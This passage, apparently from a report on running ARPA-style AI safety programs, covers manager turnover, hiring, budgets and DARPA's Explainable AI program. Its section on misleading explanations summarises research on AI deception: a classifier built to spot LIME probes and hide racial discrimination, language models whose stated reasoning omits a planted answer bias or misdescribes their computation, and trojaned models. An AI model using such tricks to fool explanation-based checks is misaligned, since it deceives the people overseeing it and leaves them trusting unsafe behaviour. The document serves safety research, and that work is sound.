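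In 2022, IARPA also extended the program beyond its founder's two-year plan, to cover more kinds of AI and to look for ways of removing trojans as well as detecting them, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Independent testers helped give the program continuity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard of results, and the testers kept sets of models that the research teams had never seen. A new manager could look at these results instead of relying on the teams' own accounts of their progress.

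Safeguarded AI, which develops tools for proving that AI-written software and other systems are safe, relied on people more than the others did. Ammann had been its technical specialist since before it began, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes her as having effectively run it alongside Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. The change of director did not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams building the tools. ARIA had begun to redirect the rest of the programme in late 2025, while Dalrymple was still in charge, and later cancelled a planned funding call. It attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they should not be blamed on the handover.

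Nobody can say how any of these programs would have gone under a single manager. Still, the cases suggest appointing a deputy at the start who could take over. This costs only a salary and avoids months of relearning. But a deputy who helped design a program will probably find it harder to cut the failing parts, and willingness to cut them is one of the main reasons for changing managers. An independent test team reduces that problem because its results don't depend on who is in charge.

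### How a manager fails

The first cause of failure Elliott gives is ignorance. A manager may misunderstand the problem, ask the wrong question about it, or misjudge which technical advances are possible. The program may also come at the wrong time.

In one of his own programs, he spent about $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of extracting causal relationships from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the custom-built system with a fine-tuned language model, which worked just as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. He considers this a technical failure because he hadn't foreseen how quickly the field would move. But he was able to abandon four years of work when something better appeared, which would have been difficult for a researcher whose conventional grant required exactly what the proposal had promised. AI safety programs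 are especially likely to need this freedom, since the systems they study can change completely between the solicitation and the final test.

Elliott also wishes he had learned sooner how much of the job is managing people. A program can have a sound technical plan and still do badly because its teams don't communicate. He said DARPA required managers to have big ideas, drive and an ability to communicate, but gave little thought to management experience, and many recruits were academics who had none.

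Ranka defines a manager's failure more narrowly, as neglecting the job, for example by setting poor goals or not looking for ways to reduce the risks. He estimates that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users, and he doesn't blame every manager whose program falls short. This standard protects people who take sensible risks. It is also convenient for the agency, which approves the program and later judges whether the manager was diligent.

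Matheny describes a more troubling arrangement at IARPA, where managers get very little training or supervision and are judged mainly on whether they get a program approved. He compares the approval process to a cross between a dissertation defence and a pitch to a venture capitalist. Judging managers this way rewards them for being persuasive at the start, while the evidence about whether they were right may arrive after they have left. A funder could correct for this by publishing each manager's original predictions and paying someone else to compare them with the results.

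Even experienced recruiters can't reliably identify good managers in advance. A DARPA office director estimated that 30% of new hires are "amazing" but said you can't know beforehand which ones. DARPA can accept that rate because it has about a hundred managers. By the same estimate, a foundation that hires one person to run one AI safety program would have a 70% chance of getting someone who isn't "amazing". It should at least copy Ranka's two-year first contract.

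### The difficulties of hiring for AI safety

The first difficulty is a shortage of candidates, because AI safety is a young field and few of its researchers have managed a dozen organisations at once. Agencies deal with this partly by dividing up the work. DARPA gives managers a small team of technical support contractors. ARIA gives a Programme Director operations staff and technical specialists, and some of Safeguarded AI's operations staff come from an outside firm, Pace. This help probably saves more time than it takes up. Elliott has also worked with Ben Reinhardt on Brains, a scheme that trains and mentors people who want to run ARPA programs. Training delays a program a little, but less than having the manager learn on the job.

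Pay is harder to fix. DARPA acknowledges that its managers often take a pay cut, and senior researchers at leading AI companies can earn many times a government salary. Short terms make the lower salary easier to accept, because managers can go back to better-paid jobs afterwards. The agencies also offer a large budget and the freedom to pursue an idea that nobody else would fund, and they can hire quickly. Ranka started work three weeks after meeting the director. Another candidate first visited DARPA on a Wednesday and moved into his office the following Monday, with a security clearance. Matheny credits the agencies' success mainly to unusual hiring powers, which let them choose creative people who challenge accepted views.

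That return creates a conflict of interest. A manager who hopes to join an AI company in three years has a reason to avoid embarrassing it now. American law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so a manager with shares in an AI company may have to sell them or withdraw from decisions about it. Withdrawing is a poor solution if the program's main purpose is to test that company's models. The law is less useful against friendships and hopes of a future job. Researchers have found that DARPA managers give more money to places where they used to work or study, possibly because they know who is good there.

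DARPA has stricter rules for the organisations it funds. In GARD, no organisation could both build defences and evaluate them. DARPA also bars a company from doing research for it while providing technical support to its offices, and applicants must disclose any such support that ended within the past year. These rules make the results more believable, but in a small field the best evaluators are often also the best builders, and they have to choose one role. IARPA usually assigns testing to federally funded research centres and university laboratories. Matheny says these centres and laboratories have reliable enough funding that they needn't worry about irritating the government. Checking for conflicts also adds paperwork to a contracting process that Ranka says already takes three months.

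The last difficulty is how much influence one person's theory can have. Dalrymple had spent five years developing his idea of using mathematics to guarantee that AI is trustworthy, and ARIA backed the programme he designed with £59 million. That is more than twice what the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had for 60 projects by February 2026. In a small field, that much money affects which subjects students choose and which laboratories grow. The best argument for letting one person decide is that a committee might never have backed such an ambitious idea. But if the theory is wrong, many good researchers will have spent years on it.

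A manager in this position may also hear few objections. When Jackel arrived at DARPA, his predecessor warned him that people who wanted funding would treat him like a king, and told him, "Do not act like a king." Jackel found that managers suddenly have many new friends and that nobody contradicts them.

Ranka's remedy is to fund several approaches to the same problem, so that a program doesn't depend entirely on the manager's favourite. Matheny wants more organised criticism. He points out that Heilmeier's questions don't cover whether the work would happen anyway, an important omission in a field where AI companies pay for much of the research. At IARPA he added questions about what would happen if rivals stole or copied a technology and which critics' opinions the manager would particularly respect. He recommends red teams, groups that look for ways to defeat a technology, and says their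 members should not be friends of the program manager, though he admits that ARPA agencies rarely use them this way.

It also helps if program managers write down their assumptions, because unwritten ones are much harder to test. Safeguarded AI began with the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA later said that events had falsified it.

All these checks take time, and AI models can change considerably in the six to eight months that DARPA needs to start a program. A funder can avoid some of the delay by having critics examine the plan while applicants write their proposals. DARPA usually gives applicants 45 to 60 days, which is long enough for a few determined critics to find the plan's worst mistakes before anyone signs a contract.

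## Turning a concern into a program: DARPA's Explainable AI

An ARPA manager starts planning a program by answering Heilmeier's questions, which can't be answered until a worry about AI is made specific. In 2015 the worry was that nobody could say why a neural network, the kind of layered model behind most recent progress in AI, gave one answer and not another. DARPA spent about a year surveying researchers, comparing strategies and settling on goals before it published the solicitation for Explainable AI, or XAI, in August 2016. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. David Gunning, who created the program, had to decide who the explanations were for and how to judge whether they were good. Those two decisions explain much of what the program did and didn't find out.

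### Heilmeier's questions and DARPA's answers

DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight questions. Most of Gunning's answers for XAI are in DARPA's solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and in his slides of the same title, which he showed bidders the day after it came out.

Gunning's plainest answer to the question *What are you trying to do?* came a year later in a program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017). AI systems at the time would label a photograph "cat" with 93% confidence without explaining why. The program would build systems that also pointed to the fur, whiskers and claws, so that users could tell why a system chose a label, when it was likely to fail and when to trust it.

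*How is it done today, and what are the limits?* Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a programmer could print out the steps. But they cost too much to build and failed in messy real conditions. Their successors learned their own internal representations, which made them more accurate but harder to explain. DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was often the most accurate method and the least explainable. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, were often the most explainable and the least accurate. Gunning drew this trade-off on a chart labelled "notional".

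*What is new in your approach?* XAI would combine machine learning with human-computer interaction and the psychology of explanation. Researchers had already explained a very simple text classifier to its users, and DARPA wanted to do the same for far more complicated models.

*Who cares?* DARPA had two users in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge amounts of video and text and recommends items to pursue. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to follow up. The other was a test operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous aircraft.

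*What are the risks?* DARPA acknowledged that measuring how well an explanation works was itself a research problem. It also doubted that most machine learning of the time could let users correct a system's mistakes, and Gunning listed that ability as "extra credit".

*How much will it cost?* Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Over four years that comes to between $26 million and $96 million, excluding the psychologists and the evaluator. Charles River Analytics reported a contract of close to $8 million for the team it led, about the most Gunning expected one team to cost over four years.

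*How long will it take?* Four years, in phases of 18 and 30 months.

*What are the mid-term and final exams?* In the first phase, each team would demonstrate its system on problems of its own choosing. In the second, a government evaluator would set common problems for all the teams about once a year, and the teams would then hand over their software. The psychologists had to deliver a computational model of explanation after two years, and then show that it could predict how well the other teams' explanations would do.

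The last answer is the weakest. These milestones had dates but no scores that a team had to reach, whereas ARPA-E's battery program had set targets for both storage and price. Nobody in 2016 knew what a good score for an explanation would be, and a made-up number might have been worse than none. But because no score was required, DARPA could later change the exams without any team having failed them.

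### Three ways to get an explanation

DARPA described three technical strategies in the solicitation, and let bidders combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but modifies it to produce reasons as well as answers. Engineers can choose training data or a network design that pushes the network's internal features towards things people have names for. Or they can train a second network to write the explanation, much as other networks write captions for photographs. Such a system might label a bird a downy woodpecker and give as its reason that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. DARPA noted that the second network might write an explanation without identifying the features the original network had used. That makes the method easy to apply, but the red spot may have had nothing to do with the answer.

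Interpretable models replace the neural network with something a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes and effects. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation can't misdescribe it. DARPA expected these models to be somewhat less accurate.

Model induction treats the original model as a black box. Software varies the inputs, records how the outputs change, and fits a simpler model to the pattern. DARPA's example was LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It works on almost any classifier because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. Charles River's team used a related approach on software that detects pedestrians. The team added and removed concepts to see which ones changed the result, though it also probed the model's internals.

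DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems, including groups led by Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Raytheon BBN. Each had to build a model and an interface to show users the model's explanations. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) lists five teams working on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed what psychologists and philosophers knew about explanation and advised the others. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, a role for which DARPA accepted no bids.

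### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha held that a test of a model's explainability had to include a user, because the purpose of an explanation was to help the user. They therefore ruled out measuring explainability automatically, though they said it would be convenient.

In the design for the first evaluation, people performed a task with an AI system. Some saw an explanation for every recommendation or action. Some saw partial explanations, so that researchers could tell which parts mattered. Others used the same system with its explanations switched off, and a control group used a conventional state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the last two groups shows whether making a system explainable has made it perform worse.

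The researchers asked users how satisfied they were with the explanations and recorded how well they did the task. They tested each user's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, by asking for predictions of what it would do in new situations. They also assessed whether users' trust was appropriate, meaning that users relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. This is a more demanding standard than whether trust increased, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer raises trust but should lower the score.

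The experiments at Oregon State University, one of the eleven teams, show how difficult this was in practice. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. The AI controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. One group got no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the AI was attending to. A third saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both.

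Participants guessed the AI's move at each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only those who had both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than those who had none. In every group, how well participants guessed varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that anyone improved over time.

A later experiment by the same team had better results. Participants looked for ten flaws in the reasoning of an AI that played a game based on StarCraft II. All of them had the same explanations, but one group also followed a review procedure adapted from the US Army's, predicting what the AI should do and then writing down what had happened and why. That group reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of its reports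 were correct. The improvement came entirely from giving people a method for using the explanations, so the team would not have found it by comparing one explanation with another, as it had done in the tank game.

### Results

About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them, in person or by video, and the other 10,800 worked through an experiment alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

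Turek took over the program from Gunning and later summarised the results of its user studies in the slides of a talk, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. Explanations that took too much mental effort to interpret could make users perform worse. Each finding is a single line on a slide, without an effect size, and pools studies with different tasks and users. The findings are a reasonable guide to where explanations might help, but not to how much.

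Some individual results are more concrete. A team at Rutgers, working with GE Healthcare, showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at identifying the condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm in particular. A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people spot models with planted trojans. Berkeley researchers let users give a self-driving system advice in plain language, which raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. Turek reports that the advice also made the driving safer, which matters because extra trust in an equally unsafe car would have been a bad result.

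Berkeley's team also developed Guided Zoom, which uses explanation methods to correct an image classifier. It finds the part of an image that supports a prediction and compares it with the evidence that supported the same label in training. If the classifier identified a bird's species from the wrong part of its body, Guided Zoom may choose another label. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird images, which removed about 15% of the errors, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gain is modest, but it is evidence against DARPA's assumption that explainability has to reduce accuracy. The result doesn't show whether explanations help people, because only the software used them.

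Two parts of the 2016 plan didn't survive. The first was the common test problems. Gunning and co-authors (2021) write in their retrospective on the program that it quickly became clear that trying many approaches on many kinds of problem would be more valuable. Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a scoring system for the user studies, which graded features such as the choice of task, the participants, the hypothesis and the analysis. This probably made for better studies, but a high grade meant only that a team had tested its explanations properly, not that the explanations were useful. Without common problems, DARPA also lost its best way to compare the teams. One was working on medical images, another on cooking videos and others on strategy games, and nobody could put their results on a single scale.

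The program also failed to produce a computational model of explanation, which the retrospective calls "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead produced descriptive models, which set out the steps by which an explanation might change what a user understands and does. These helped the evaluators decide what to measure, but couldn't predict how well a particular explanation would work. A predictive model would have let developers discard bad explanations without recruiting hundreds of people to try them.

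Gunning and co-authors found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, which supports DARPA's decision to require that mix. The program also produced XAITK, a public toolkit that collects its code, papers and reports. The retrospective's largest claim is that XAI stimulated research on explanation outside the program as well as inside it. That may well be true, but the people making the claim had managed, advised or evaluated the program, and interest was already growing before the first contract, with LIME, for example, developed independently of XAI.

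### Explaining to users and interpreting mechanisms

XAI researchers tested what helps people use an AI system well, such as information that helps them decide when to rely on it. Someone worried about the safety of advanced AI may instead want to know which computations inside the model produced its behaviour, and whether it would deceive the people in charge of it. An explanation can help users decide when to rely on a system and still be wrong about those computations.

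In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates the total, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, as taught in school. That account doesn't match what the model did, even though a user would find it clear and satisfying and could even use it to predict the model's next answer.

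DARPA chose its side of this distinction deliberately. Gunning and Aha explain that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. In the solicitation, DARPA suggested techniques that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. For an analyst sorting through false alarms, a plausible rationalization might be good enough if it tends to expose bad recommendations. But it is no use for detecting deception, because a deceptive model would also produce plausible rationalizations.

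The program did fund some work on mechanisms. MIT researchers on Raytheon BBN's team used network dissection, which looks for individual units that respond to a recognisable concept, such as a wheel. They could then follow the most strongly activated path to a given output. Berkeley's team treated generating accurate explanations and choosing useful ones as separate challenges. Testing whether users can predict a system's behaviour is also an indirect check on an explanation's accuracy, since people with a false picture will often guess wrong.

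But that check covers only the situations in the test. A model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to cheat would pass, and so would a false explanation of its good behaviour. Gunning and Aha's list of measures includes the accuracy of an explanation only as a user rating, and users are badly placed to judge it.

This was a sensible choice for the models of 2016. DARPA's analysts and operators needed help with the mistakes of systems such as image classifiers, which did not scheme. The program's leaders seem to have still seen things this way at the end. In the retrospective, Gunning and co-authors recalled the excited press coverage of 2015 and wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity". This was an opinion, since XAI had not studied the question, and it soon looked premature. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of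 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By then XAI's contracts had ended, so no manager could redirect its eleven teams towards tests for deception.

### Explanations that mislead

Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that explanations could be convincing and wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values inside a trained network with random ones, erasing what it had learned. The saliency maps meant to explain the network's output should then have changed completely, but with some popular methods they hardly changed. Those maps behaved much like software that traces the edges in a picture, and they looked persuasive because the edges outline the object.

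*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues (2020), showed that a model can be built to defeat model induction. LIME learns about a model by feeding it altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. Slack's team built a classifier that recognised the altered inputs and gave harmless answers to them, while discriminating by race in real cases. The resulting explanations pointed to harmless features. The experiment shows that a method which never looks inside a model can fail if the model can distinguish test inputs from real ones. It doesn't show that models will learn to do this on their own, because the team designed the deception themselves.

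Language models then made rationalisation easy, because they can write fluent explanations of their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but the step-by-step reasons they wrote for their choices almost never mentioned the pattern.

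Even a truthful explanation can lead people to rely on a system too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people answered questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

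This seems to conflict with Turek's report that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) may reconcile the two. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They helped little when the maze was easy or when using the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. XAI's own findings about hard tasks and mental effort fit this pattern. But safety researchers worry most about hard tasks where the explanation is also hard to check.

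A future program could catch some of these problems by adding an experimental condition in which users see a plausible but false explanation. XAI's design compared full, partial and missing explanations, but didn't include false ones. If users trusted the false explanation as much as the true one, the researchers would know they were measuring persuasion. They would need models whose decision process they already knew, such as models they had trained to use a particular shortcut.

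### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the leading work on mechanisms now happens inside AI companies. It has produced results like the one about addition, but it is still patchy. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers became less ambitious over the same period. One of their main tools had been the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to label. In March 2025 they reported that these features did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and they made the tool a lower priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It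 would choose problems that mattered directly for safety and judge its progress by performance on measurable tasks. Like Gunning, they had decided that understanding needs a use before anyone can test it, though their users are the people developing and overseeing the model.

OpenAI has returned to something like XAI's interpretable models. Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which most of the connection weights were zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They could then isolate the few connections that performed a simple task. These models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, so there is again a trade-off like the one Gunning drew in 2016, except that interpretability now requires more computing power instead of reducing accuracy.

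Interpretability research has more sources of funding than it did when XAI began. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for their own teams. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million from investors, more than the highest estimate of funding for XAI's eleven development teams over four years. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research also covered interpretability. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a new program on interpretability, control and robustness.

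With so much private money available, a new public program would need a good answer to Jason Matheny's question of whether the work would happen anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to build tools that help them understand and improve their models, but weaker reasons to pay outsiders to prove that those tools give false reassurance. An ARPA agency could fund that work. It could use the same blind tests on deliberately flawed models that would suit a search for alignment measures.

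## Setting the budget, the number of teams and the length

A manager with a well-framed problem still has to decide how much to spend, how many teams to hire and how long to give them. The costs of earlier programs are a reasonable starting point, although the public figures are incomplete.

### What the programs cost

DARPA breaks down its spending by program in the budget justifications it sends to Congress each year. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for Explainable AI (XAI) in fiscal 2017, the year its research began. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These figures total about $73 million, excluding the program's final year. The 2020 figure may be too high, because DARPA requested $22 million for 2019 and the program received $18.8 million.

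The same documents cover Assured Autonomy, a program that grew out of XAI and worked on guaranteeing the safety of autonomous machines that learn. Between the two editions, XAI's budget for 2018 fell by exactly $1 million and Assured Autonomy's rose by the same amount. DARPA appears to have moved money from one program to the other, though it doesn't explain the change.

GARD's budget figures are missing for 2021 to 2023. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for 2020. DARPA asked for $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). If each of the three missing years cost $10 million to $17 million, the whole program cost between $63 million and $85 million. Contract announcements don't narrow this down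 much. Intel described its four-year GARD project with Georgia Tech only as "multimillion-dollar". A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million from DARPA for work on the same problem, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*.

| Program | Dates and length | Public figures | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | 2017 to 2021, four years | $73.4 million for fiscal 2017 to 2020, including a $26.1 million request | Fiscal 2021 |
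| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Funded from fiscal 2018 | $58.8 million for fiscal 2018 to 2020, including a $25.6 million request | Later years |
| GARD (DARPA) | Fiscal 2019 to 2024, with four years of research planned | $6.1 million (2019), $17.2 million requested (2020), $10 million requested (2024) | Fiscal 2021 to 2023 |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | From 2019, planned for two years and later extended | None | Everything |
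| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Still running in 2026 | £59 million in total | Spending by year |
| AI Forge (DARPA) | From 2026, in projects of 12 months | At most $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, plus computing | Program total |

IARPA's budget is secret, but the testing costs Jason Matheny gave for a typical unclassified program imply that such a program costs about $10 million a year in total. At that rate, TrojAI would have cost about $20 million over the two years that Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) described. TrojAI may have spent more than usual on testing, since IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* names four testing partners and four main research teams.

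DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, suggested projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first call then capped each award at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. Five awards a year at the cap would cost $7.5 million, not counting computing.

These are ordinary sums for DARPA. Grayson's figures for 2020 imply about $35 million a year per manager, or $140 million over a typical four-year stay. XAI averaged about $18 million a year, roughly half the yearly figure per manager, which is consistent with managers running more than one program. In 2018 its budget averaged about $1.3 million for each of thirteen groups, which were eleven development teams, a team of psychologists and an evaluator.

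All three DARPA programs with yearly figures also started small and grew. DARPA attributed much of the growth to wider testing, which can't begin until the teams have built something. A funder who splits a budget equally across years will probably have too much money at the start and too little when the tests get expensive.

### Many small teams or a few large ones

The calculations from here on use assumed probabilities. They show how the choices affect one another, and they aren't estimates for any real program.

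Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. The chance that five teams all fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. With eleven teams, as in XAI, it is 91%. Each extra team adds less than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points and the eleventh adds two.

But teams in one program are seldom independent, because all of them have accepted the manager's premise. If there is a 50% chance that the premise is false, and no team can succeed if it is, the figures halve to 34% and 46%. Even a hundred teams couldn't raise the chance above 50%. Dividing the eleven teams between two unrelated premises, each with a 50% chance of being true, would help more. With five teams on one and six on the other, the chance of at least one success is 58%.

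Funding several approaches protects a program only against the risks on which those approaches differ. XAI's variety of techniques protected DARPA if any one of them failed, but not if detecting deception turned out to matter more than helping users.

A few large teams can still be better. If a manager gave the money for five small teams to two large ones, each would need a 43% chance of success to match the original 67%. That is plausible for work with a minimum practical size. A secure test facility, for example, needs full-time engineers, and a fifth of its budget might buy nothing usable. A manager with fewer teams also has more time for each. Joshua Elliott found he lacked that time when he ran too many DARPA programs at once.

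Everything so far assumes that one success is enough. If five teams each build a different part of a single system, and each has an 80% chance of delivering, the chance of getting all five parts is 33%. Hiring a second team for one of the parts raises it to 39%. A manager designing such a program should keep the number of essential parts small and pay for a spare team where failure is most likely.

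DARPA chose to spread AI Forge's awards across many problems. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), slides from a talk by the program's manager, lists fifteen challenges for the first cycle. With only several awards a year, few of those challenges can have two teams, so DARPA will find it hard to tell whether a project failed because of a bad idea or a weak team.

### Paying in stages

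ARIA planned a much larger bet for the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. It then planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the call for that second phase in June 2025. (ARIA later cancelled the award because AI had advanced faster than it expected.)

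Suppose the first phase of such a plan costs £1 million, the second costs £18 million, and there is a 50% chance that the funder stops after the first. The expected cost is £1 million plus half of £18 million, or £10 million, compared with £19 million if the funder commits to both phases at the outset.

That saving is only worthwhile if the funder stops the right projects. If half of all projects like this would succeed and the other half would fail however well the teams worked, funding every project without a first phase would cost £36 million per success. Stopping every bad project after a first phase would reduce this to £20 million. But if the decision to stop were no better than a coin toss, it would also end half of the good projects, and each success would cost £40 million, which is more than with no first phase.

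Writing a proposal is a good test of whether a team can plan and organise itself, which mattered to ARIA because it wanted an organisation with strong governance and security. A small experiment that might fail would be a better test of whether the research will work. Short first phases also discourage some applicants, since a researcher with a secure job may not leave it for a contract that could end in a few months.

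### Eighteen months or four years

Progress elsewhere can make a program's question irrelevant before the program ends, as language models did to Elliott's work on extracting causal relationships from text. If there is a 30% chance of this each year, the question has a 59% chance of still being relevant after eighteen months and a 24% chance (0.7^4) after four years. DARPA usually needs six months between approving a program and starting the research, and adding that delay reduces the four-year figure to 20%.

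Long programs therefore need a much better chance of technical success to justify the wait. If the five teams each have a 20% chance of success over four years, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. A success counts only if the question is still open at the end, and the chance of that is 24%, so the overall chance is 16%. Five teams working for eighteen months would match this if each had only a 6% chance of success, and at the same annual cost they would need less than half the money.

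This conclusion depends heavily on the 30%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the question has a 66% chance of surviving four years, and a manager can worry much less about length. The right figure also varies within AI safety. A defence for one kind of image classifier may be out of date within two years, whereas the problem of writing down what people want from a system has outlasted many generations of software. Some theoretical work has almost no chance of producing a result in eighteen months, so the 6% would be unattainable.

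Recent programs have moved towards short cycles. AI Forge's projects last 12 months, and DARPA expects to issue new calls about every six months. Marge's slides contrast this with "multi-year, rigid government procurement". In Safeguarded AI's current cybersecurity call, ARIA has teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses. Sprints this short limit how much work a team can waste on a bad idea, but they favour problems on which a team can show progress that quickly. One-year awards also make it hard for a university to recruit doctoral students.

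A manager can fund different projects for different lengths of time. A small theory group could have four years, with a review each year, while teams that test methods on current models get a year at a time. That would protect slow work without tying most of the budget to assumptions about which models people will be using in four years. The theory work may also speed up, though. In its call, ARIA asks teams to use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical, so a proof that needs a large team now may need a much smaller one later. That possibility is a reason to be wary of long commitments to routine proof-writing, but it doesn't justify delaying work on which properties to prove.

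### An open call or a chosen team

Open calls can find people the manager has never heard of, and frequent calls let the manager change the questions as AI changes. The burden falls mostly on applicants. AI Forge accepts one abstract per university in each cycle, and its forum has 129 participating institutions. If they all competed for five awards, fewer than 4% would win. Applicants invited to present in person would generally also have to pay for their own travel.

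ARIA accepts proposals for its cybersecurity call at any time, reviews them every quarter, and reserves the right to make no awards in a given round. This is useful because a funder with a fixed deadline and money to spend may settle for the best of a weak set of proposals.

Choosing a team directly is quicker, and makes more sense when very few organisations could do the job or when everyone else in the program will depend on the work. DARPA chose XAI's evaluator this way. But the manager doesn't see what other teams would have offered. An open call is usually worth the delay for research ideas, since someone the manager doesn't know may well have the best one, but the case for choosing directly is stronger for a shared set of tests, where continuity and independence matter more than originality.

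### What tens of millions can and can't buy

These programs are large by the standards of safety research outside the AI companies. XAI and Safeguarded AI each had a larger budget than the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call. No reliable figure exists for spending across the whole field, partly because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety.

These budgets are tiny next to the cost of developing AI. Marge proposes in his slides to build on "$3T already spent". He gives no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale, but it is about 40,000 times XAI's budget. DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security, and even that is less than a tenth of 1% of $3 trillion.

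An ARPA program therefore can't train its own frontier models. Stanford University's AI Index estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, more than twice the budget of DARPA's XAI program for its first four fiscal years. AI Forge will rely on frontier companies to donate access and computing. Applicants have to estimate their computing needs separately from the $1.5 million cap, and DARPA has set no fixed limit on how much computing they can request.

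Tens of millions of dollars can pay for data and tools that many other researchers use. In 2021 DARPA released GARD's test system, datasets and tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists, that much of TrojAI's data had become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. He said Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the program, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. A manager has an interest in saying this, but use by an outside institute is better evidence of value than the number of papers the program produced.

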